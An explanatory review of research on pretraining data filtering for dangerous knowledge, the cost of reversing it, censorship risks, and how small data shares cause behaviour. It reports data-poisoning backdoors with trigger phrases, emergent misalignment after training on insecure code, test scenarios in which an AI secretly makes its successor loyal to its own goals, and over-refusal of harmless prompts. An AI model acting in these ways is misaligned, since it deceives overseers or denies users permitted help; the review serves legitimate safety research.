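A model can learn to insult people without reading many insults, because insults consist mostly of common words. But it is unlikely to learn a technical fact, such as the melting point of a rare alloy, unless its corpus includes one of the few passages that state it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that this is why removing text can stop a model from learning particular facts but is less reliable against abusive language or a willingness to help with harmful requests. The hypothesis would reconcile their results with those of Maini and colleagues, whose filtered models they retested and found no more consistently resistant to retraining than unfiltered ones.

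### A keyword list, then a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues, mainly at EleutherAI (a non-profit research group) and the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), wanted a model that knew little of the biology relevant to weapons. They measured this with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions written by experts. For safety, the questions cover related but fairly harmless facts.

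The filter has two stages. A large language model first drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the unwanted subject. Software then searched every document in the corpus for these terms and kept any document with fewer than two of them, about 91% of the total. A small classifier, trained partly on documents that experts had labelled, determined which of the rest to delete. It can distinguish a paper on a dangerous pathogen from a leaflet about washing salad. Because the search had already cleared most of the corpus, the classifier added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

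The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with more scientific and instructional material. They filtered the web text with the keyword list alone, deleting every flagged document, 8.42% of the total. A strict version of the filter did the same to the final 50 billion tokens and removed 9.36% of the documents. A milder version also ran the classifier on the flagged documents in that final text and removed 4.96%, because the classifier cleared almost half of them. In the milder version, the team replaced the removed documents with ones the classifier had cleared, so that the model still saw a similar amount of science.

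Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, against 25% for guessing, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. The filtered models showed no apparent loss on tests of common sense or of general knowledge outside biology.

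Filtering had a clearer advantage after further training. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but the filtered models still lacked the removed knowledge. They also withstood more than ten times as much deliberate retraining on the removed subject as models with post-training safeguards.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to go further by adding documents with false biology to the final training text. This gave no convincing benefit, and training on such documents often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to find shortcuts in the questions.

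### Anthropic's smaller reduction

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The team compared six ways of recognising harmful documents and chose a small language model trained on labelled examples. To compare filtered and unfiltered training fairly, they drew the filtered corpus from a larger pool so that both corpora had the same number of documents.

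At the team's preferred threshold, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

Scores on MMLU, prose and code did not fall significantly, and the results for mathematics were noisy. Anthropic did not report what share of the text it removed, so it is hard to judge how precise the filter was. The unfiltered model also scored less than nine points above chance on dangerous knowledge, so there was little for filtering to remove.

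Classifiers that do well on artificial examples may not do well on real text. Of the six classifiers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, following written instructions, was the best at sorting documents that language models had written for the test. But when the researchers used it as a second check on the small model's decisions about real pretraining text, the filter slightly increased harmful knowledge instead of reducing it. The researchers think real documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

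### Removing medicine word by word

Both teams deleted whole documents, but dangerous facts can also appear in documents about something else. GPT-2, for example, learned some French from phrases quoted in the English pages it was trained on. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore tried deleting individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, a closely related field.

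Suppose a local history page has one sentence about how the town's doctor treated malaria. Document filtering either deletes the page or keeps the treatment. Token masking lets the model read the whole page but doesn't train it to predict the medical words. The training loss becomes

loss = −(m_1 × log p_1 + m_2 × log p_2 + … + m_n × log p_n)

Here p_t is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and m_t is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. Token removal uses the same loss but also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it. Masking keeps the sentence coherent, but the model may learn something about medicine from the context. Removal prevents that but leaves gaps in the text.

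Rathi and Radford labeled tokens with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's activations into many features that people can often interpret. They found 600 features related to medicine. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it activated one and was next to a medical token. The second rule catches phrases such as "insert the catheter", in which only the last word is obviously medical. Labeling a whole corpus this way would take too much compute, so they used the labels to train a small classifier. The classifier reads the text on both sides of each token, which it needs to distinguish a virus in a patient from one in a computer.

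They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu and measured the effect of filtering as a loss of effective compute. If a filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute, the slowdown is 30. For the largest models, the slowdown on medical text was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal.

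The factor of 7,000 is less certain than the factor of 30 because it seems to come from extending the trend below the smallest model trained. Training computation for such models grows roughly with the square of their size, so the smallest unfiltered model would have used about 1/870 as much as the largest. Other tests also show a large effect. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored near chance. When another model judged their answers to common health questions, token filtering had cut correctness by a factor of about ten or more, and one answer described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly and had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

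In a separate comparison of models with 521 million parameters, token filtering worsened prediction of medical text as much as document filtering did, but it worsened prediction of biology text less. Both methods became more effective as models grew, because the unfiltered models improved at medicine faster than the filtered ones.

### What happens when the labels are wrong

Even Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens. To see how much such errors matter, they flipped some of its decisions at random, turning medical tokens into ordinary ones and the reverse. If the classifier is right with probability a and they flip a share r of its decisions, the new error rate is

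error = 1 − a × (1 − r) − r × (1 − a)

If a filter is 89% accurate, randomly flipping one decision in ten raises its error rate from 11% to about 19%. The filter lost much of its effect with the first small increases in error, and further increases mattered less. Random flips are a simplified test, because a real classifier is more likely to miss a whole type of text, such as medical advice in slang. The model could then learn a coherent part of the subject from the text that got through.

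A developer with a poor classifier can lower its threshold, which raises recall but lowers precision. Suppose a stricter setting catches 98% of the medical tokens instead of 80%, but also deletes a fifth of all harmless text. A tenth as much medical text then gets through. Rathi and Radford found that such aggressive filters come closer to the ideal of a model that is bad at medicine and good at everything else, provided the developer can train a large enough model. At any given size, though, the aggressive filters also made models worse at non-medical text. They tested models only up to 521 million parameters, and a developer who is already short of text may not be able to spare the harmless text that the filter deletes.

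Token filters can also be trained on crude labels. When the researchers labelled whole sentences or documents and gave every token inside the same label, the resulting filters were only slightly worse, although the gap widened with model size. In another test, a stronger classifier trained on a weak classifier's labels outperformed the weak one at classifying tokens but did worse than it at classifying documents. Being able to use crude labels matters for dangerous subjects, where the few people qualified to label text have little time.

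### Why ignorance can make refusal easier

Removing toxic text can make a model worse at recognising abuse. Rathi and Radford tested whether removing medical text similarly makes a model worse at recognising medical questions, by training their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests. Models trained with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and refused ordinary requests not notably more often. Models trained with token masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

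Their explanation is that a model trained with token removal has seen few medical terms, so it can refuse correctly by separating unfamiliar words from familiar ones. It can't recognise abuse that way, because it has seen the words of an insult in harmless text and has to judge how the writer is using them. This difference makes the two results compatible.

A further test supports this account. Probes trained on the filtered models' activations distinguished medical text from other text about as well as probes trained on the unfiltered models' activations, but they were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. The filtered models evidently represent different parts of an unfamiliar subject in much the same way. A developer could make such a model refuse every question on a subject, but not refuse only the unsafe ones. The document-filtered model may have done poorly because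 the documents that passed the filter still contained medical phrases, which would make unfamiliar words harder to distinguish from familiar ones. Rathi and Radford did not test that explanation directly.

### Virus proteins and the price of restoring them

The facts a developer removes usually still exist elsewhere, and anyone who has the model's weights can train it on those facts. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other institutions measured how much protection the removal still provides. They studied models that learn to fill in missing parts of protein sequences, much as a language model predicts words. Biologists use these models to estimate how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually release them for anyone to download,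 and some already leave viruses out of the training data as a precaution.

The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. In the largest model, filtering reduced the average rank correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations by 0.124 for viral proteins and left it almost unchanged for others. As with medicine, filtering had a greater effect on larger models. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

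The effect varied widely among viral families. Retroviruses alone accounted for about three-quarters of the largest model's loss in predicting viral sequences, and for several other families the effect on mutation predictions was close to zero. Deleting more sequences helped only a little; at 650 million parameters, removing 42 times as many increased the loss on viral proteins by a factor of about 1.6.

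Further training on the kind of data that had been withheld restored average performance to the level of the unfiltered model. This cost less than $80 in computing, even for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100. They conclude that filtering is moderately effective but does not stop someone with modest resources and the relevant data. Scale AI and several research partners likewise report that harmful knowledge may persist in a filtered biological model and that common techniques can recover it.

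Both estimates leave out the cost of finding suitable data. For proteins this is reasonable, since most sequences are public. For weapons-related text, O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the main obstacle. The WMDP datasets and questions, which are only a harmless substitute for such text, cost more than $200,000 to create, and a real equivalent would need rarer expertise. So the protein result weakens the case for filtering mainly where the missing material is easy to download. The protein researchers also measured skill at prediction rather than the ability to cause harm, and they trained each model only once.

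It's also unclear whether the missing knowledge will be harder to restore in large models. In the protein study, both the computation needed and the amount of retraining as a share of the original training rose with model size. Rathi and Radford found that this share fell with size in their language models. They also found that filtering kept more of its protection than a leading method for unlearning a subject after training. At their largest size, the model trained without medical text needed 13 times as much retraining as the one that had unlearned medicine.

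### Losing legitimate science

Much of the knowledge that could help an attacker also helps people who develop vaccines or track outbreaks. If a filter keeps the text these people need, a capable model may still be able to work out what is missing from the related biology and chemistry left in the corpus. Removing enough text to prevent this could make the model much less useful to scientists.

The experiments only partly show whether removing dangerous text makes a model less useful to scientists. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found no significant loss on school and university questions in chemistry and biology, and O'Brien and colleagues could maintain the amount of science in the corpus by substituting harmless documents. But a model could answer all of these textbook questions correctly and still be less helpful to a virologist, which none of these studies measured.

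A developer that runs its own service could instead offer two models. Rathi and Radford suggest a filtered model for the public and a complete one for trusted users. The developer could make the complete model by training the filtered one on the missing text. Anthropic has since tested a method called GRAM, which puts dangerous knowledge into a separate module that the developer can switch off. GRAM matched data filtering at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Either approach would keep the knowledge available to scientists whom the developer has approved, but not to a researcher who relies on a downloaded model because no company has vetted her.

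### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use a fact supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers and asked the models each one with and without its abstract. Given the abstract, the filtered models answered well. This weakness would matter more for a model that can search the web by itself. Adding circuit breaking made the models answer badly even with the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood retraining and supplied text together.

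They reply that a person who can give a model the right document could simply read it, so the model adds little. That is fairly convincing for a single abstract, but less so for an agent that finds fifty papers and works out how they fit together, which takes a person much longer. Rathi and Radford argue that a model without background knowledge has to reason at greater length about what it finds, which gives software that monitors its reasoning more chances to detect misuse. This protects only a service whose operator does the monitoring. On such a service, the model's ability to use supplied text can even be an advantage, because the operator can give trusted users access to a restricted library without training a second model.

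### The same filters in the hands of censors

The same methods can remove subjects that aren't dangerous. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that safety researchers are also supplying tools for censorship, including pretraining filters. A keyword list can remove a historical event as easily as a pathogen, and a classifier can remove a political viewpoint that has no fixed vocabulary. Of the methods they examine, filtering the corpus changes the model most deeply, but it is also the most expensive to misuse because it requires training a model from scratch.

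Ball and Hackemann cite press reports that Chinese companies remove "problematic" text before training and keep lists of politically sensitive keywords, while the Communist Party's newspaper has built a training corpus of approved material. The effects can also spread unintentionally. Studies have found that Western models withhold some information when prompted in simplified Chinese, which Ball and Hackemann attribute to state censorship of the text available in that language. Such a gap can arise even if the developer filters nothing, and the developer would have to look for uncensored sources to close it.

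One reply is that governments can censor without this research, for example by banning foreign models. Another is that courts and laws in democracies limit such abuse. Ball and Hackemann accept both in part, but point out that many countries lack those protections and that American law might even protect a private company that slants its own model. They want safety research to continue, but with a wider choice of models, independent audits of how developers train them, and standard tests of what a model suppresses. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the leading developers that mention filtering harmful text don't say precisely what they removed or how much.

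The protein study is also relevant to this argument. If retraining is easy, people who can download a censored model and still have the missing history can put it back, just as others can restore dangerous biology. Making filters more resistant to retraining would make both harder. Publishing everything a filter deleted would expose political censorship, but it would also give attackers a collection of dangerous text, which is why O'Brien and colleagues released their models and kept the deleted documents private. An auditor with confidential access could check for censorship without that risk, unless the government doing the censoring also controls access.

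## How small shares of text change a model's behaviour

A filter always misses some harmful text, and a developer may hope that the rest of the corpus dilutes it. If one document in a thousand is harmful, the other 999 ought to outweigh it. But a model predicts what follows a particular prompt, so documents unlike the prompt have little influence on the answer. For prompts of kind c, a model that had learned its corpus perfectly would give a harmful continuation the probability

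p(harmful | c) = h(c) / (h(c) + g(c))

Here h(c) is the number of documents in which harmful text follows that kind of prompt, and g(c) is the number in which harmless text does. Suppose 300 web pages answer questions about fever with dangerous advice and 300,000 answer them sensibly. The probability of dangerous advice is then about 0.1%. If the same 300 pages answered a question that no other page mentions, the probability would be 100%, and a billion more pages on other subjects wouldn't lower it. Real models learn imperfectly and carry over what they learn from one kind of prompt to another, so we need experiments to find out how much other text dilutes harmful text in practice.

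### Documents about AI systems

The web contains many stories, articles and research papers about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training a model on such text makes it more likely to choose similar actions. The study compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on about 50 billion more in a final phase called midtraining. The models differed only in their training text about AI.

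The test has 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI system designs its successor and can either give the successor the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the system's own goals. The second action is misaligned, meaning it goes against what the developers want. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios from articles and textbooks on AI safety.

The team trained one model on unfiltered text. For another, it used keyword lists to remove AI-related documents, 9.30% of the pretraining data, and replaced them with other text from the corpus. It trained the remaining two on the unfiltered text plus machine-written documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents showed AI systems facing the test scenarios, behaving badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. They covered only the 2,671 scenarios based on articles. The team held out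 the 1,503 based on textbooks to see whether the effect would spread. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Text about AI | Article scenarios | Held-out scenarios | Article scenarios, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| About 1% on misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| About 1% on well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

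Adding 1% of well-behaved examples had a far larger effect than removing 9.30% of the corpus. The formula gives one possible reason. Suppose 0.02% of the original text shows an AI system facing a choice like these, and the AI misbehaves in half of that text. After the developer adds 1% in which the AI always behaves well, it misbehaves in only about 1% of the relevant text. By the same reasoning, adding 1% about misbehaving AI should have raised the figure to 99%, but the model chose the misaligned action only 51% of the time, and its answers to the held-out questions didn't change.

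All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by preference training. For the last column, the prompt also included an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on documents about well-behaved AI kept a 25-percentage-point lead over the unfiltered model. The model trained on documents about misbehaving AI also behaved better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier to correct, as in the 4chan experiment. But this model's misaligned choices had already fallen sharply early in midtraining, while the proportion of documents about misbehaving AI in its training text was unchanged, and the team has no clear explanation for that.

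The timing of the added text also mattered. When the researchers added documents about misbehaving AI only during midtraining, the model chose the misaligned action 67% of the time before post-training and 42% after it. When they added the documents in a short extra phase after midtraining, the figures were 74% and 43%. Both versions used about a tenth as many machine-written tokens as the version trained on such documents throughout. Documents about well-behaved AI were also effective in the extra phase, and the resulting model chose the misaligned action 9% of the time after post-training.

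These tests measure which of two answers a model predicts for an AI assistant. They don't show what the model would do over a long task with real tools. The added documents also closely resembled the test, which may explain much of their effect. Old novels such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a kind AI companion, did much worse than documents based on the scenarios. Two public models of similar size trained without any of these documents, AI2's OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, chose the misaligned action 8% and 13% of the time under the same prompt, so other ways of training can reach similar scores.

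The team trained each model only once, at a cost of about $35,000, so some of the odder results may be due to chance. Adding documents about well-behaved AI throughout training also lowered the average score on seven general tests from 49% to 45%.

### Planted documents with an unusual trigger

Someone who wants to tamper with a model can put documents on the web and wait for a crawler to collect them. This is called data poisoning. In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the corpus, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more text.

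In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text. They planted documents that taught the models to write gibberish after an unusual trigger phrase. A few hundred of these documents were enough at every size, though a smaller set did not work. The number needed did not grow with the amount of clean text, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much of it as the smallest.

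The same pattern appeared in a model with 6.9 billion parameters, this time with a trigger that made it switch from English to German. The success rate depended on how many planted examples the model had read, and the proportion of clean text around them made little difference. The number of examples also mattered more than their proportion when they were planted in post-training to make a chat model comply with harmful requests.

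Clean documents don't contain an unusual trigger, so g(c) in the formula is zero however large the corpus grows, and the model only needs enough examples to learn the association. Thousands of sensible pages counteract ordinary harmful text, such as dangerous advice about fever, and a larger crawl adds more of them. The poisoning result therefore doesn't mean that a few hundred rude or mistaken pages will change how a model usually writes.

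Training on more clean text slowly weakened the switch to German, and the rate depended on how the team had mixed in the planted examples. The pretraining experiments tested only gibberish and language switching, which are simple to learn and measure. It is less clear whether the same number of documents could teach a much larger model a more complicated behaviour that survives post-training.

### Bad examples in post-training

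Post-training uses much less text than pretraining, so a few thousand examples can have a large effect. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then gave harmful answers on subjects unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that training on secure code did not cause it, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes.

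The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effect at a rate of about 20% in GPT-4o and 50% in GPT-4.1. But such rates depend on the model that judges the answers and its threshold, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes, so they are most useful for comparisons within one study.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, varying the share of bad ones to find at what share misalignment appears. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the examples were subtly wrong health advice, or when 75% were insecure code.

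They also used a sparse autoencoder to look for a cause. The feature that controlled the effect most strongly activates on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give harmful answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models give fewer. The researchers suggest that a model learns many kinds of character in pretraining, and that training it on bad advice makes it more likely to act like a villain, because a villain would give such advice, and so to show a villain's other habits too. A narrow set of examples can thus bring out behaviour that the model learned from a much larger body of text. The feature was already more active in models trained with only 5% bad examples, although those models showed no misalignment in the test.

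The misalignment seemed easy to reverse. Training the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Training it on correct health advice, though unrelated to code, reduced the score to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

Dubiński and colleagues found that good examples can hide misalignment without removing it. They mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and asked the usual test questions. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. They then asked the same questions but told the model to format its answers as Python code.

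| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, answering as code | GPT-4.1, answering as code |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

For GPT-4o, the format of the answer affected misalignment much more than raising the share of insecure code in the training data from 20% to 90%. Under the formatting instruction, some misalignment remained when only 5% of the examples were insecure. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes that included poison, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

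Training on good examples afterwards had similar limits. Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations passed the ordinary test but still misbehaved when prompts resembled the insecure-code training data. So the quick repair at OpenAI may have been less complete than it looked.

Developers can also add an instruction to each bad example saying that the behaviour is acceptable in this case. This method, called inoculation prompting, resembles labelling toxic text. It prevented misalignment on ordinary questions, but the added instruction then triggered it, as did some harmless instructions with similar wording.

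The share of bad examples in a dataset is a rough measure of their effect because some examples influence the model more than others, as *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) argues. Two datasets that are each 10% bad could change a model's behaviour quite differently.

### Safety examples and refusals

A small number of good examples can also change behaviour broadly. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained models on 20,000 general instructions plus 100 to 2,000 examples of safe replies to harmful requests, most of them refusals. Without the safety examples, the main model gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions they checked. Adding 500 to 1,000 of them, roughly 2% to 5% of the total, made its answers much less harmful without lowering its scores on general tests.

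After training with 2,000 safety examples, the model was overly cautious about more than half of 50 harmless prompts that resembled dangerous ones, such as "How can I kill weeds?" The researchers suspect that the training data had too few such harmless requests. The phrasing of the examples also mattered. Models trained on harmful questions, such as how to break into a house, were less safe when a user phrased the request as an instruction to write a guide.

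The wording of the training replies may matter more for over-refusal than their number. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares replies that only state a refusal with replies that only explain what is wrong with the request. Llama 3.1 8B answered 48% of the harmless prompts in a standard test after training on 256 plain refusals, and 24% after training on 1,024. With either 256 or 1,024 explanations, it answered 71%. None of these versions complied with more than 6% of harmful requests.

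Refusals can also take the place of useful examples. In *The Poison of Alignment*, Bekbayev, Chun and colleagues (2023) argue that refusals harm a model's reasoning. They removed refusals and similar uninformative answers, about a third of their post-training data, and the model's MMLU score rose from 45.6 to 49.3. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single test on their chatbot company's private data, and the removed answers may have been poor in other ways. The finding is compatible with Bianchi and colleagues' result, since safety examples never made up more than a tenth of the training data in Bianchi's study.

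### Unsafe pictures in an image corpus

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) measured dose and response more directly in *No Safe Dose*. They trained the same image generator on collections of about 8 million images with different shares of unsafe ones, such as violent or sexual images. They then gave each model 1,000 harmless prompts and 9,000 prompts designed to produce unsafe images, and used a classifier to assess the results.

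| Unsafe share of training pictures | Unsafe output, harmless prompts | Unsafe output, adversarial prompts | Unsafe output, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 18.3% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 0.9% | 22.8% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 28.2% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 0.5% | 29.2% | 26.4% |

Unsafe output rose with the share of unsafe pictures in the training data and then levelled off. When the model was trained on the original collection, in which 1.2% of pictures were unsafe, 20.6% of its output was unsafe. Nine in ten prompts invited unsafe pictures, however, and the model produced 16.6% unsafe output even without any flagged training data. The unsafe pictures in the original collection therefore added only about four points, so the researchers' description of the result as a 17-fold amplification is misleading.

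The team tested whether the 16.6% came from unsafe pictures that the classifier had missed in the "clean" collection. They removed every picture that any of four classifiers flagged and retrained the model, but 13.6% of its output was still unsafe. With real photographs and other web images instead of machine-made pictures, the "clean" model's rate was 23.1%. Missed pictures seem too rare to explain these rates, and the researchers think the model can combine harmless elements into a harmful scene. For instance, it could learn about knives from cookery pictures and frightened faces from film stills. Nudity and sexual content increased most with the share of unsafe training pictures, while hateful content and self-harm showed no clear trend. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' idea that filtering works best when the unwanted output requires specific material.

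To separate the effects of share and count, Friedrich and colleagues put the same 96,000 unsafe pictures into collections of 8 million and 1 million. Output was unsafe 20.6% of the time with the larger collection and 26.2% with the smaller one. However, every model trained for the same number of steps, so pictures in the smaller collection were repeated about eight times as often. The team also kept the unsafe share at 0.6% and doubled the length of training. The rate of unsafe output rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%, which suggests that share matters more than the total number of times the model is trained on unsafe pictures.

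Later training undid part of the benefit of filtering. After the team trained the cleanest model further on attractive pictures that all four classifiers labelled safe, its unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. It was still safer than the models that had started with unsafe pictures and received the same further training, but by a smaller margin than before.

### Share, count and context

The image and poisoning results probably differ because of how much harmless material competes with the harmful material. The words in a request for a violent picture also appear in the captions of harmless pictures, so adding harmless pictures changes what the model associates with those words. Clean text can't do this for a trigger phrase that it never contains. A rare dangerous fact is more like the trigger phrase, since few documents discuss it at all. This may be why Rathi and Radford's medical filter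 lost so much of its effect with the first small errors. For such facts, a developer needs to know how many relevant documents the filter missed, because even a tiny share of the corpus can be enough to teach the model the fact.

The post-training studies don't separate share from count as clearly. Bianchi and colleagues always used 20,000 general instructions, so adding safety examples raised both their share and their count. They could have separated the two by adding the same 500 examples to 200,000 instructions. The OpenAI team kept the total at 6,000 examples, so the number of bad examples rose with their share. Tice and colleagues' results depended on when the model read the documents as well as how many there were.

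Context affected the results at every stage of training, and ordinary test prompts would have missed several of these problems. The poisoned models wrote normally without the trigger, and the models trained on insecure code behaved well unless a prompt resembled that training. About 1% of the pictures the image models produced from harmless prompts were unsafe, whatever their training data contained.

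## Measuring how often a filter is wrong

The documents a filter catches don't show how many harmful ones it missed. For example, suppose 0.1% of the documents in a corpus of 1 billion are harmful, and a filter removes 90% of the harmful documents and, by mistake, 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990,000 | 989,010,000 | 999,000,000 |
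| Total | 10,890,000 | 989,110,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

The filter's recall is 90%, but its precision is 900,000 / 10,890,000, or about 8%, so about eleven of every twelve documents it removes are harmless. The filter in the earlier example had a precision of 50%, mainly because harmful documents were ten times as common there.

A test set can hide this problem. If a developer tries the same filter on 1,000 documents, half of them harmful, it flags 450 harmful documents and 5 harmless ones, so its precision on the test is 99%.

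Amazon's filter had an even lower precision in practice. In a letter to the US senator Chuck Grassley, Amazon reported that in 2025 it removed 1,098,047 items of possible child sexual abuse material from public web data before training its models. Human reviewers later confirmed 4,376 of them, a precision of 0.4%, and the company withdrew its other reports to the American clearing house for such material. According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), Amazon set a broad threshold to avoid missing anything. For material this serious, losing a million harmless items from a huge collection is a minor loss. Losing 1% of the harmless text in the invented example also does little harm, unless most of the lost text comes from one group of writers, as happened with C4's word list.

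### Why recall is harder to measure than precision

To measure precision, a developer can draw 3,000 of the removed documents at random and have people read them. About 248 will be harmful, so precision is 8.3%, give or take one percentage point. This means the filter caught roughly 800,000 to 1 million harmful documents.

Recall also depends on the number it missed. Only about 1 in 9,900 of the kept documents is harmful, so a random check of 3,000 kept documents will find none about 74% of the time. Finding none doesn't mean that none are left. If a share p of the kept documents is harmful, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

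(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 documents, the limit is 0.1%, or about 989,000 harmful documents among those kept. The developer can therefore guarantee a recall of only

900,000 / (900,000 + 989,000) = 48%

The true recall is 90%, but the check can't rule out that the filter misses half the harmful text. Nor can it show that the kept documents are cleaner than the original corpus, in which 0.1% of documents were harmful. If the reviewers find one harmful document, they would naturally estimate that the filter missed 330,000, more than three times the true number.

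Estimates of a filter's recall improve slowly as the sample grows. To show that recall is at least 80%, reviewers would have to read about 13,200 kept documents without finding a harmful one, but a sample that large would contain at least one about three-quarters of the time. To estimate the number of missed documents to within about 20%, they would need to find nearly 100 of them. That would require reading about 950,000 documents, which would take one person almost nine years at a minute per document.

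### Checking high-scoring documents more often

The filter's scores can make this search more efficient. Documents that scored just below the cut-off are more likely to be harmful than those that scored near zero, so a developer can divide the kept documents by score and check a larger share of the high-scoring ones. This is called stratified sampling. The table shows the 100,000 missed documents divided among three invented score bands, with the same total of 3,000 checks as before.

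| Score | Kept documents | Harmful documents | Documents checked | Harmful documents expected in the check | Documents that each find represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the cut-off | 10 million | 60,000 | 2,000 | 12 | 5,000 |
| Middle | 100 million | 30,000 | 500 | 0.15 | 200,000 |
| Low | 879 million | 10,000 | 500 | 0.006 | 1.76 million |

The developer has to weight the results back to the size of each band:

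estimated number missed = sum over bands of (documents in band) × (harmful found / documents checked)

If the reviewers find 12 harmful documents in the top band and none elsewhere, the developer multiplies 12 by that band's weight of 5,000 and estimates that 60,000 of the kept documents are harmful. Without the weights, the developer would apply a rate of 12 in 3,000 to all the kept documents and estimate nearly 4 million.

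The estimate of 60,000 is good for the top band but omits the other 40,000 missed documents, so recall appears to be 94% instead of 90%. The method would be right on average over many repetitions, because a check would occasionally find a harmful document in a lower band and raise the estimate by 200,000 or more. A developer who uses it once will usually overestimate recall. The guarantee is also weaker than before, because by the rule of three, finding no harmful documents in 500 checks of the low band still allows for more than 5 million there. Stratified sampling is therefore most useful when the missed documents have fairly high scores, and does little to find harmful text that the filter scores as perfectly safe.

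### Searching for hard cases

OpenAI faced the same shortage of examples when it built a classifier to moderate prompts and model output. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* that only 0.017% of sampled prompts contained hateful threats, or about 1 in 5,900. Most random samples of 2,000 prompts would contain none.

The team therefore used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose what people label next. The classifier scored a large random batch of prompts. People then labelled some prompts drawn at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. The team retrained the classifier on the new labels and repeated the process.

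In a test with three rounds of about 2,000 prompts each, roughly 40% of the prompts chosen this way were undesirable in some respect, compared with 3.4% of prompts chosen at random. The largest increase was in hateful threats, which were 22 times as common as in the random samples. That multiple is imprecise because the random samples seem to have contained only about two such prompts in total.

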